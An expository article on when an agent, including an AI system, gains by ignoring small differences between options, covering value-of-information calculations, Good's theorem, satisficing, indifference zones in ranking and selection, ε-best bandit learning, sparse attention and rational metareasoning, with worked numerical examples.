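# When an AI system should ignore differences in outcome too small to matter

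## What a threshold can apply to, and why a costless maximiser needs none

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm or machine) should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. The standard theory assigns each possible outcome a number, called a utility, according to how good it is for the agent. It ranks options by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet on a fair coin whose two outcomes have utilities of 12 and 6 has an expected utility of 9. The theory's slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is "Choose the act with the highest expected utility". An agent that always does this is a maximiser, and it takes the best option however small that option's lead.

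Choosing takes time, computation, money or human attention, which together make up its decision cost. A machine that compares options to the last decimal place can use more of these resources on a close choice than it gains by picking the better option. Designers therefore give such machines thresholds, below which they stop looking, thinking, asking or comparing. Some thresholds reflect a real decision cost, but others are numbers added to the agent's values that reflect no such cost, and these can make it choose badly while saving nothing. To tell them apart, we need to know what quantity the threshold applies to. The most obvious candidate, how much better one option is than another, is a poor guide to when an agent should stop investigating.

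### What information is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which yields 10 units of utility for sure, and option B, which yields 12 or 6 with equal chance. B has an expected utility of 9, so a maximiser takes A. Now suppose the agent can find out what B will yield before it chooses. Half the time it will learn that B yields 12 and take B, and the other half it will learn that B yields 6 and take A. Its expected utility before finding out is therefore (12 + 10)/2 = 11. The value of the information is the gain over choosing at once, which is 11 − 10 = 1. If finding out uses up 0.5 units of utility, it is worth doing, but if it uses up 1.5, the agent would average 9.5 when it could have had 10 by choosing at once.

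For two options with uncertain payoffs A and B, and with E standing for the expected value, the general formula is

value of perfect information = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]).

In the first term the agent learns the payoffs and then picks the larger, while in the second it makes a single choice based on average payoffs. The formula leaves out the resources used to learn the payoffs, which the agent has to subtract separately.

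Information is valuable to the agent only if it could change the agent's choice. If B's utility were either 9 or 5, the agent would choose A in both cases, so finding out which would be worth nothing. Evidence can also be too weak to change the choice. Suppose the agent can test the original B, and the test is right 80% of the time. A favourable result raises B's expected utility to 10.8, so the agent switches to B, and after an unfavourable result it keeps A. The average is 10.4, which makes the test worth 0.4. If the test were right only 60% of the time, a favourable result would raise B's expected utility to just 9.6, still below A's 10. The agent would update its beliefs but choose A whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing.

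Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, turned this reasoning into a general method for valuing an experiment before anyone runs it. For each possible result, the analyst works out which act would be best, then averages the expected utilities of those acts over the results. They called this preposterior analysis. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) used the same difference to set the most that a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing.

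### A small gap is no reason to stop looking

Now suppose B yields 20 or 0 with equal chance. Its expected utility is 10, the same as A's, so without more information either choice is equally good. But an agent that learns what B will yield before choosing gets 20 half the time and 10 the other half, for an average of 15. The information is therefore worth 5, five times what it was worth when the options differed by 1.

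If information costs 1.5 in both cases, an agent with the rule "stop investigating once the gap is under 0.5" gets both wrong. When B pays 12 or 6, the gap is 1, so the agent buys the information and ends up 0.5 worse off. When B pays 20 or 0, the agent declines information that would have left it 3.5 better off.

A few more versions of B show how little the gap settles. A pays 10 throughout.

| B pays, with equal chance | Expected utility of B | Gap between A and B | Value of perfect information |
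|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 or 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10.1 or 9.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 9 or 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 100 or −100 | 0 | 10 | 45 |

The information is worth 5 in one row with a gap of zero and 0.05 in another, and it is worth the most in the row with the widest gap. If the spread is the distance from B's average to either of its payoffs, then in every row the information is worth half the amount by which the spread exceeds the gap, or nothing if the gap is at least as large as the spread. So for a given spread, a smaller gap makes investigation *more* valuable, contrary to the intuition that close choices deserve less attention.

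One version of the intuition is sound. If A is worth 10, B is worth 9.9, and the agent can learn nothing further about either, then it loses 0.1 in expectation by picking B by mistake. A small gap limits what the agent loses by choosing carelessly among its present estimates, but not what it loses by leaving those estimates as they are.

### Three quantities, three thresholds

An engineer who writes "ignore anything below 0.01" therefore has to specify what the 0.01 measures. It may measure the value of further information or of further computation. An agent with this threshold stops when the next observation or calculation would gain it less than the threshold amount. If that amount is the cost of the observation or calculation, the agent is making the same comparison as in the example above, where the cost was 1.5.

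A value threshold, usually written ε, applies to the difference in expected utility between two options. If the difference is less than ε, the options count as equally good, and the agent may choose between them by habit, chance or some other criterion. Such preferences form a semiorder, and they can leave the agent open to a money pump, a series of individually acceptable trades that returns it to where it started but with less money.

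A probability threshold applies earlier, to the probabilities used to calculate expected utility. The agent treats any outcome less likely than the threshold as impossible. Suppose B yields 8, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 8,000. Its expected utility is about 16, so a maximiser prefers it to A, but an agent that rounds one in a thousand down to zero values B at 8 and chooses A. A value threshold of ordinary size would not have had this effect, because B's expected utility is about 6 higher than A's. There was also nothing to investigate.

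### Why free information never hurts a maximiser

If looking, thinking and comparing cost nothing, a maximiser has no use for any of these thresholds. For the threshold on information, this follows from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts the puzzle that prompted it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A gambler might judge a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On the view Ayer was attacking, probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, so each of the gambler's figures is correct relative to its own evidence, and it is hard to see why the better-informed one is preferable. Good replied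 that using the better-informed figure leads to choices with at least as high an expected utility, and often higher.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent can choose among several acts now, or first run a free experiment and then choose. Split each act's expected utility into parts, one for each possible result of the experiment, and write f(j, k) for the part of act j's expected utility that comes from the cases where result k occurs. In Good's setting, with hypotheses Hᵢ and utilities u,

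f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) u(Aⱼ, Hᵢ).

An agent that chooses now must take one act for all results, so the largest total it can get is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that waits can take a different act for each result, and gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second total is never smaller than the first, because the agent that waits can still take the same act for every result. When B yields 20 or 0, option A contributes 5 from each result, while B contributes 10 from the good one and 0 from the bad. Choosing now gives the larger of 5 + 5 and 10 + 0, which is 10. Choosing afterwards gives 10 from the good result and 5 from the bad, which is 15. The two totals are equal only if one act is among the best for every result, as with the 60% test.

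Others reached this result before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and a proof in L. J. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

The theorem rests on assumptions that Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The experiment must be free, and it must leave the world and the available acts unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check it, so he can't use it when he needs it. The agent must also be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then pick the best act. A prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment reveals has good reason to refuse the experiment, and so does a compulsive loser who knows that, once informed, he will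 pick the worst act available.

The last assumption concerns the theory of choice. Good worked in Savage's framework, where the agent's act has no bearing on which state of the world obtains. The theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had performed the act. Skyrms shows this with Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second, transparent box holds a thousand. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it holds the million. If the agent is offered a free look inside, and told that the predictor is just as reliable about people who get this offer, it will decline. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking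 both would be evidence that the opaque box is empty. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion clearly false and turns to the presuppositions of the proof.

These exceptions don't support a threshold. In each, the agent has a reason to refuse a particular observation because of what observing would do or what it would reveal about the agent, and that reason does not depend on the stakes being small. The costless match test, for example, is a bad idea however much depends on the match.

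In other respects, the theorem holds more widely than Good showed. He assumed that the agent learns something for certain, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that only makes a claim more or less probable. Skyrms then showed that the argument needs only a condition of self-trust. On the supposition that it will come to assign some claim a probability of 0.7, the agent must assign that claim 0.7 now, and likewise for every other value. The condition doesn't require an outside observation, so it also covers an agent that only thinks. Thinking that uses no time or other resources therefore never lowers a maximiser's expected utility, provided the agent trusts the probabilities it will reach.

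No theorem is needed for the other two thresholds. A maximiser that can tell 10 from 9.9 at no cost, but treats them as equal, risks losing 0.1 and saves nothing. A maximiser that leaves an unlikely outcome out of its calculation is not ranking its options by expected utility, and will sometimes choose the worse one. Someone might still defend a probability threshold by arguing that expected utility gives tiny chances too much weight, but that is an argument for changing the theory. Within expected utility theory, a threshold can be justified only by a decision cost.

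### Where the costs come in

Good claimed his theorem only for observations of negligible cost. The economist Herbert Simon had started with agents for whom that cost is never negligible. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, traces Simon's idea of satisficing to a book of 1947, and Simon formalised it in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. A satisficer has an aspiration level and accepts any option that reaches it, without looking for the best. Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards anything above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon argued that it doesn't matter that $25,000 is better than $16,000 if offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before he sees the next. Satisficing can also greatly reduce the search. In two chess positions that Simon tried, he estimated about 10²⁴ possible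 sixteen-move sequences, but searching for a clearly good move rather than the best required fewer than 100 lines of play. He refused to treat satisficing as maximising with search costs subtracted, because a real organism does not generally know those costs. His appendix shows that the seller's ideal acceptance price on any day equals what he can expect to get by holding out and continuing to choose well, and that calculating it requires nearly complete information about future offers. Without that information, he starts high and adjusts as offers come in.

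Good instead included the costs in the calculation. In his terms, type I rationality means maximising expected utility as if thinking were free, and type II rationality means doing so after allowing for the cost of thinking. A type II agent may therefore be right to leave a question open or act on a rough estimate. Raiffa and Schlaifer held much the same view of their own methods. They agreed that reasonable people satisfice far more than they optimise, and recommended formal analysis only for the parts of a problem where the decision maker believes it will be worthwhile. A type II agent derives its threshold from its costs, whereas Simon's agent sets an aspiration level and then corrects it by experience. However, working out whether more thought is worthwhile also takes thought, and an agent that worked out the exact cost of every such calculation would never finish.

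### A quick upper bound

An agent can keep that calculation short by using a bound. When choosing between two options, it should never give up more than half the standard deviation of the difference between their payoffs to find out which is better. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the agent thinks the difference might vary around its average.

To see why, write D for the payoff of A minus the payoff of B, and μ for the average of D, so that the gap is |μ|. The larger of any two numbers equals half their sum plus half the distance between them. Apply this to both terms of the formula for the value of perfect information, and the half-sums cancel:

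value of perfect information = ½ (E|D| − |μ|).

The average absolute value of a quantity is never more than the square root of its average square, so E|D| is at most √(μ² + σ²), which is at most |μ| + σ. Substituting gives a value of at most ½(√(μ² + σ²) − |μ|), which is at most σ/2. This bound holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation. It also holds for imperfect information, which is never worth more than perfect information about the same payoffs.

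When B pays 20 or 0, D is 10 or −10, σ is 10, and the bound is 5, which is exactly what the information is worth. When B pays 12 or 6, σ is 3 and the bound is 1.5, so at the price of 1.5 the agent could at best break even. The sharper bound, which also uses the gap, is about 1.08, which rules out the purchase.

For many distributions, the value of perfect information is well below the σ/2 bound. If D is normally distributed, perfect information is worth about 0.4σ when the options have equal expected payoffs, 0.083σ when one leads by one standard deviation, and 0.0085σ when it leads by two. A cost above σ/2 therefore means the agent should stop investigating, but a lower cost doesn't prove that investigating is worthwhile. The bound also depends on the agent's own estimate of σ. An agent that is too sure of its payoffs will set σ too low and stop investigating in the cases where it has most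 to learn.

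## Picking the best of several nearly equal options from noisy measurements

Suppose a delivery company wants to know which of two schedules earns more, and can test them only in a simulator. Traffic and orders vary, so profit differs from one simulated week to the next, and the company has to compare each schedule's average over many weeks. Simulating more weeks makes the averages more precise but takes more computing time. If the schedules are nearly equal, the company may need to simulate an enormous number of weeks to learn which is better, and will gain very little from knowing.

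Statisticians call this problem ranking and selection. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) traces it to the 1950s, when researchers were comparing grain yields and drug treatments. Once a test had shown that the candidates' averages differed, the researchers wanted to know which candidate was best.

### The smallest gap worth detecting

No procedure with a fixed number of trials can pick the better of two options at least 95% of the time whatever their true averages. If the options tie exactly, the procedure picks at least one of them at most half the time. If that option's true average were slightly higher, it would be the better option, but the trial results would look almost the same, so the procedure would still pick it at most about half the time.

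Bechhofer (1954), in *A Single-Sample Multiple Decision Procedure for Ranking Means of Normal Populations*, avoided the problem by weakening the guarantee. The designer chooses a gap δ, the smallest difference in true averages worth detecting, and the procedure guarantees a correct choice with a set probability only if the best option leads every other by at least δ. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) defines the indifference zone as the cases where the lead is smaller than δ, and the preference zone as all the others.

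This δ applies to the true gap, not the gap between the agent's current estimates. Two schedules with equal estimates after three runs may still differ a lot, and Bechhofer's procedure keeps testing them. After 50,000 runs, equal estimates are good evidence that the true gap is small.

*On The Asymptotic Efficiency of Selection Procedures for Independent Gaussian Populations* (2017) introduces δ as an assumption needed to control the probability of error, and adds that it can also represent the experimenter's level of indifference. These two meanings differ because an experimenter may still care about a gap that would take too many measurements to detect. The delivery company, for example, prefers any extra profit, however small, and would take the better schedule if it knew which one that was.

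### What a reliable choice costs

To find the cost, suppose that single trials of either option vary around its true average with a standard deviation of σ. The company runs n trials of each option and picks the one with the higher average. The difference between the two averages then varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), and the company chooses wrongly if chance pushes that difference below zero. Within the preference zone, this is most likely when the true gap is exactly δ. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time, so for 95% reliability the company needs

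δ = 1.645 σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/δ² ≈ 5.4 σ²/δ².

With σ = 1, that is about 540 trials of each option at δ = 0.1 and about 54,000 at δ = 0.01.

Testing gains less when the options are closer, even though it then needs more trials. If the true gap is δ, choosing by coin toss loses δ/2 on average and choosing with 95% reliability loses 0.05δ, so testing gains 0.45δ, which is 0.045 at δ = 0.1 and 0.0045 at δ = 0.01. Making δ ten times smaller divides this gain by 10 and multiplies the number of trials by 100. At δ = 0.1, testing beats a coin toss only if each trial uses less than about 0.00004 units of utility, and at δ = 0.01 the limit is a thousand times lower. This is the strongest case for ignoring small differences, because the number of trials needed rises most steeply where there is least to gain.

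The number of trials needed per option rises only moderately as options are added. With ten options, splitting the permitted 5% of error equally among the nine rivals shows that about 13σ²/δ² trials for each are enough. But with three or more options, the guarantee doesn't rule out some bad choices. Suppose the best option leads the second by half of δ and the third by ten times δ. This case is in the indifference zone, so the guarantee does not apply, and a procedure could satisfy it and still pick the third option too often. The designer wants an option within δ of the best. Hong and colleagues report that Bechhofer's procedure picks one with the set probability, but that Eckman and Henderson found counterexamples for some other procedures with the same guarantee about the preference zone.

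Later procedures test in rounds and drop an option once it falls too far behind, which saves trials on clearly bad options. But a standard family of these procedures takes many more observations than necessary when there are many options, because it relies on a loose bound on the probability of error, according to *Efficient Fully Sequential Indifference-Zone Procedures Using Properties of Multidimensional Brownian Motion* (2021).

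In 2016 Fan and colleagues devised a procedure that doesn't need δ. It keeps testing until one option's lead crosses a boundary that widens as the trials accumulate. It picks the best option with the set probability however small the true gap, as long as there is one. But it will probably never stop if two options are exactly equal, so Fan and colleagues also described a version that uses a δ to end the testing.

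Even when differences smaller than δ are ignored, the number of trials may have no limit known in advance. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) lists this as a drawback of indifference zones. The paper uses indifference zones inside simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes deliberately accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. It suggests that picking the better of two solutions may matter little there when they are nearly equally good, because the search might have accepted the worse one anyway.

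### Deriving the stopping point from the cost of a trial

One objection is that δ is arbitrary. Chick and Gans (2007), in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, write that "statistical significance is not the same as financial significance", and point out that most work on indifference zones leaves out the cost of the trials.

The 95% reliability target is just as arbitrary. Suppose the true gap between the company's schedules is 0.1, σ is 1 and each trial costs 0.0000416, the break-even price. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.05 on average. Running the full 541 trials of each schedule costs 0.045, and the remaining 5% chance of error loses another 0.005. The total is again 0.05, so testing to 95% reliability gains the company nothing over the coin toss. With only 130 trials of each, the company picks correctly 79% of the time, losing 0.021 through errors and spending 0.011 on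 trials, for a total of 0.032.

Chick and Gans instead have the manager maximise the expected value of the project she finally chooses, after subtracting the cost of each simulation and the loss from delay. Chick and Frazier (2009), in *The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach*, worked out the case where each trial costs c and delay costs nothing. The agent can adopt an untested option or fall back on one with a known payoff m. After t trials, where t also counts the agent's prior information as if it were trials, it should continue only while its estimate for the untested option lies between m − w and m + w, with

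w = c^(1/3) σ^(2/3) b(σ^(2/3) / (c^(2/3) t)).

Chick and Frazier computed the function b numerically, using a continuous-time approximation, and the same b works for every c, σ and m. The agent stops when the estimate is far enough from m that further trials are unlikely to change the choice, and otherwise continues. The distance required shrinks as trials accumulate, so eventually even a slight lead is enough to stop. The rule doesn't use a δ or a set probability.

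A designer who prefers to keep δ can derive it from the same quantities. For the delivery company, testing breaks even when 0.45δ equals the cost of 10.8σ²/δ² trials, which gives

δ ≈ 2.9 c^(1/3) σ^(2/3).

The powers of c and σ match those at the front of Chick and Frazier's formula. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the smallest gap worth detecting becomes ten times smaller. If a designer keeps δ at 0.1 while trials become much cheaper, δ no longer reflects the cost of a trial.

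The economic approach requires payoffs and trial costs in the same units, as well as prior beliefs about the options. Its results hold on average over those beliefs, whereas Bechhofer's guarantee holds for every set of true averages in the preference zone. With several untested options, Chick and Frazier have no exact solution and use heuristics. Their later paper *Sequential Sampling with Economics of Selection Procedures* reports that these heuristics outperformed earlier procedures in numerical experiments. The objection therefore holds against a δ picked for convenience. When nobody can estimate the cost of a mistake, a δ chosen with the cost of trials in mind is a reasonable substitute.

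### Settling for an arm within ε of the best

Machine learning studies this problem as the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. Each of K arms gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. In best-arm identification, only the quality of the final choice counts. In the relaxed version, the agent must choose an ε-best arm, meaning one whose average reward is within ε of the highest, with probability at least 1 − p. Bandit papers usually write δ instead of p, so their δ is a permitted chance of error, not a gap in average reward.

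*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) sets out the standard results and uses them for learning in games. The simple method pulls every arm about log(K/p)/ε² times and picks the one with the highest average. Median Elimination pulls all the arms, discards the worse half, and repeats with more pulls for each survivor. The number of arms falls faster than the pulls per arm rise, so the total is only about K log(1/p)/ε², which is smaller than the simple method's total by a factor that grows with the number of arms. This matches a proven lower bound, so no algorithm can remove the 1/ε² in general. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) credits the first lower bound of this kind to Mannor and Tsitsiklis in 2004.

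A tolerance, ε, reduces sampling most for the arms closest to the best. In a bound from *On the Optimal Sample Complexity for Best Arm Identification* (2015), the number of samples needed to rule out an arm grows roughly as 1/gap², with ε replacing the gap wherever ε is larger. If three arms trail the best by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, the samples they need without a tolerance are in the proportion 4 to 100 to 1,000,000. With ε = 0.05, the last figure falls to 400 and the other two stay the same. A tolerance also helps with exact ties. *An ε-Best-Arm Identification Algorithm for Fixed-Confidence and Beyond* (2023) proves a bound on the expected number of samples that holds for any set of averages, including those where several arms tie for best.

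### Learning an action that is good enough

Rewards earned during the search matter for many systems, but best-arm identification ignores them. A website that tests advertisements on real visitors, for example, loses revenue every time it shows a bad one. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Tse and Van Roy, 2017) proposed a learner for this setting that, like Simon's satisficer, aims for an action that is good enough and easier to find than the best one. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) developed the theory.

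The main example has a huge number of arms. Each arm gives a fixed reward, which the agent believes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After t pulls, the chance of having found the best of K arms is at most t/K, so with a million arms the agent is unlikely to find the best one in any reasonable time. But an agent that tries the arms in order can expect to find one with a reward of at least 1 − ε in about 1/ε pulls, however many arms there are.

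Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm, does badly here. At each step, the agent draws a reward for every arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. With enough untried arms, one of them nearly always draws higher than any arm the agent has tried, so the agent keeps trying new arms instead of settling on one. In the satisficing version, the agent pulls the first arm it has already tried whose drawn reward is within the tolerance of the best possible reward, and tries a new arm only if none qualifies.

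Russo and Van Roy measured performance by discounted regret, which is the total shortfall from the best possible reward, with each shortfall multiplied by the discount factor γ for every step of delay. With unlimited arms, Thompson sampling falls short by ½ per step on average, so its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − γ)). The satisficing learner's search adds at most about 1/(2ε) to its regret, where ε is its tolerance. The arm it settles on then falls short by ε/2 on average at every later step, which adds at most ε/(2(1 − γ)). Lowering ε therefore improves the final arm but lengthens the search. The sum of the two bounds is smallest at ε = √(1 − γ), where it equals 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, the tolerance is 0.1 and the regret is at most 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling.

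The tolerance in this example depends only on how much the agent values future rewards, and a maximiser would choose almost the same one. A maximiser's cut-off is the reward at which it is indifferent between keeping its present arm for good and trying one more. That reward is (1 − √(1 − γ))/γ, which is 0.909 for γ = 0.99, while the satisficing learner accepts anything from 0.9 up. Thompson sampling loses by so much because it ignores delay, so its loss is not evidence that satisficing is better than maximising when the maximiser takes delay into account.

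In simulations with 250 arms and a tolerance of 0.05, the satisficing learner's loss per step fell much faster in the early periods than Thompson sampling's, with or without noise in the rewards. Another simulation, closer to the website's problem, had 400 arms, each with known features that affected its reward plus an effect of its own. Over 50 periods, the satisficing learner earned 1.21 per period, Thompson sampling earned 0.67, and a satisficing learner that ignored the features earned 0.79. Most of the improvement therefore required learning from similar arms as well as settling early.

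For the general case, Russo and Van Roy bound the regret by the sum of the target action's discounted shortfall and a term that grows with the information needed to identify that action. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first arm within 0.05 of the best takes about 5.7 bits, however many arms there are. The theory doesn't always give a usable tolerance, though. In a further simulation with noisy rewards over T periods, Russo and Van Roy set the tolerance to 3/√T and describe the 3 as somewhat ad hoc. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error how to act in a changing environment. The agent can save effort by learning a simplified model that still supports good decisions.

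### Ignoring inputs instead of options

An agent can also save effort by ignoring some of the facts that bear on a choice. The economist Xavier Gabaix proposed a rule for this, the sparse max, in *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (2014). The rule describes people, who cannot think about thousands of variables at once, but the same calculation applies to a program that has to pay for its data.

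Suppose the best action is a sum of influences, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and that missing it by some distance costs half the square of that distance. Each xᵢ is a deviation from its usual value, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σᵢ, and the deviations are uncorrelated. The agent chooses a level of attention mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and acts as if the deviation were mᵢxᵢ. Its expected loss is then

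½ Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)² bᵢ²σᵢ².

Attention has a cost of κ per unit, which adds κ Σᵢ mᵢ. An increase in mᵢ reduces the loss at a rate of (1 − mᵢ)bᵢ²σᵢ² and adds to the cost at a rate of κ. Setting these equal gives

mᵢ = 1 − κ/(bᵢ²σᵢ²), or zero if that is negative.

Ignoring a variable altogether costs ½bᵢ²σᵢ². The agent therefore gives it no attention once that loss is κ/2 or less.

For example, a bakery's ordering program might start from the usual order and adjust it for the day of the week, the weather and televised football. The standard deviations of these effects (each bᵢσᵢ) are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, in hundreds of loaves. If κ is 0.04, the program gives the day an attention of 0.96, the weather 0.84 and football zero. Its loss from imperfect orders is 0.009 and its attention penalty is 0.072, for a total of 0.081. With full attention to all three, the total would be 0.12.

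Gabaix's rule produces partial attention because the penalty for attending to a variable is proportional to the amount of attention. If the penalty is instead a fixed amount for each variable used, the bakery should either use the forecast in full or ignore it. Gabaix prefers the proportional penalty because behaviour then changes smoothly, and because fixed penalties make general problems intractable, since n variables give 2ⁿ possible sets to consider. He also contrasts his rule with the economist Christopher Sims's rational inattention, in which the agent sees the world through noisy signals. Such an agent is right to respond to a signal only in part, but Gabaix finds these models too hard to solve in most cases.

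Selective attention also produces an error. If all prices and a shopper's budget rise by 10%, nothing has changed in real terms, so a maximiser buys the same goods as before. Gabaix's shopper notices some prices more than others. The goods whose prices he watches more closely seem to have become relatively more expensive, so he buys less of them.

Whether any of this is justified for a machine depends on κ. Gabaix treats κ as a psychological cost, but a designer can measure what it costs a machine to fetch and process a variable. Suppose the bakery's program could look up another 200 influences, each as small as football. Ignoring them all loses 1 unit in total, while attending to them would cost 8, so the program is right to leave them out. If the data were free, leaving them out would still lose 1 unit but save nothing.

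If the 200 influences rise and fall together, their combined effect has a standard deviation of 20, and ignoring it loses 200 units. Gabaix's general formula includes the correlations between variables, so it would account for this loss. A program that checks each variable separately against a threshold would discard all 200, even though reading one would be enough to infer the rest.

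## A program that stops thinking when more thought is not worth its cost

When the delivery company simulates another week, it works out more of what its own model implies but learns nothing new about the world. A chess program that looks one move further ahead does the same, and so does a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Rational metareasoning is the theory of which computations a program should run and when it should stop and act. It treats each computation as an action that uses resources and whose only possible benefit is to improve a later choice. I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way in 1968, as an application of his type II rationality. Eric Horvitz and his colleagues at Stanford and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley developed the theory in the late 1980s.

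### What a computation is worth

Write b for the program's present beliefs, b′ for its beliefs after some computation, and U(a) for the utility of action a. Then

value of computation = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | b′)] − maxₐ E(U(a) | b).

This is the formula for the value of information, with a computation in place of an experiment. The program runs a computation if its value exceeds its cost, and acts when no such computation is available. Many papers subtract the cost in the definition of the value, so the program stops when no computation has a positive value. The two rules are equivalent.

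Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, applied the idea to a program that advises doctors in intensive care. A 75-year-old patient suddenly has difficulty breathing, and the program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, she may have a cardiac arrest. If she isn't, the ventilator may lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The utilities of the possible outcomes determine p*, the probability of respiratory failure above which treatment is the better choice.

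The program calculates the patient's probability from a network of 37 medical variables, which it splits into 144 subproblems. Each subproblem takes about 12 seconds, so solving them all would take nearly half an hour. But each solution narrows the range in which the final probability can lie, and in a typical run the range halved every 36 seconds.

Suppose p* is 0.3. Once the range has narrowed to 0.35–0.85, the program should stop, because every value in the range leads to the same recommendation even though the probability is still very uncertain. If the range is 0.1–0.5, more computing could change the recommendation. Let S be the loss from withholding a ventilator she needs plus the loss from using one she doesn't need. The wrong recommendation then adds an expected loss of S times the distance between the true probability and p*. If all values from 0.1 to 0.5 are equally likely, finishing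 the calculation instantly would be worth 0.05S. The value of more computing is therefore proportional to S, but the calculation takes just as long when S is small. In sample runs, Horvitz and colleagues found that the range could exclude p* well before the program finished calculating the probability.

### One search decision, step by step

*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) estimated the value of individual steps in a game-playing program's search. Such a program looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies, gives a rough score to the positions where it stops, and assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program.

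Suppose the program's move A scores 10. Move B allows three replies, which score 8, 12 and 13, so B scores 8. The program can look further into any one of these positions at a cost of 0.2.

A closer look at A would change its score to 11 or 9, both still higher than B's 8, so the look is worth nothing. Looking into either of the replies that score 12 and 13 is also worth nothing. It can't raise B's score, because the opponent would still choose the reply that scores 8, and lowering B's score wouldn't matter because the program already prefers A.

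That leaves the reply that scores 8. Suppose a closer look would change its score to 2, 7, 9 or 14, with equal chance. If it changes to 14, the opponent's best reply becomes the one that scores 12, so B scores 12 and the program gains 2 by switching to B. With the other three results, B still scores less than A. The expected gain from looking is therefore 2/4 = 0.5, which is more than 0.2, so the program looks. It then repeats the calculation with the new scores. If the other reply had scored 9 instead of 12, B could not have scored above 9, and the program would have had no reason to look, however unreliable the score of 8 was.

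For scores that can take any value, let α be the score of the best move so far and p(x) the probability density of another move's score after the computation. The value of the computation is then

∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x above α.

Russell and Wefald tested the method at the board game Othello against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which searches to a fixed depth and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Both programs scored positions in the same way. Russell and Wefald's program won soundly while examining significantly fewer positions. It had to generate all the replies to a position at once, so Russell wrote a version that could generate them one at a time, which he describes in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (posted online in 2013). Against alpha-beta at a depth of two moves, the new version won eight games and lost eight, examining 9,280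 positions to alpha-beta's 44,866. At a depth of six, it won six games and lost two, examining 76,371 positions to alpha-beta's 4,640,323, about a sixtieth as many.

Eight games are too few to show that Russell's program was the stronger player at a depth of six, but the reduction in positions searched is far too large to be luck. The counts leave out the time the program spent valuing its own computations, which offset some of that saving. Russell also tuned the cost of time at each depth until his program played at least as well as alpha-beta, so the cost does not measure what a second was worth.

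### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

In the example, the program calculated the value of each look as if it would have to move immediately afterwards. This assumption makes the calculation much simpler, but Russell and Wefald themselves showed that it does not hold in general.

Suppose option A has utility 10 and option B has utility 8 + X + Y, where X and Y are each +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance. Working out either one reduces utility by 0.1. If the program works out only X, B's expected utility becomes 9.5 or 6.5. Both are below 10, so the program would still choose A, and the computation has no benefit. The same is true of Y. A program that looks one step ahead therefore chooses A without working out either.

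But a quarter of the time X and Y are both favourable, and B is worth 11. A program can work out X, and then work out Y only if X is favourable. This plan gains 1 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.25. Each step costs 0.1, and the program always works out X but works out Y only half the time, so the average cost is 0.15 and the net gain is 0.10. The plan is worth following at any cost below about 0.17 per step, but the one-step rule stops at any cost above zero, so using the rule loses the most when the cost is just above zero.

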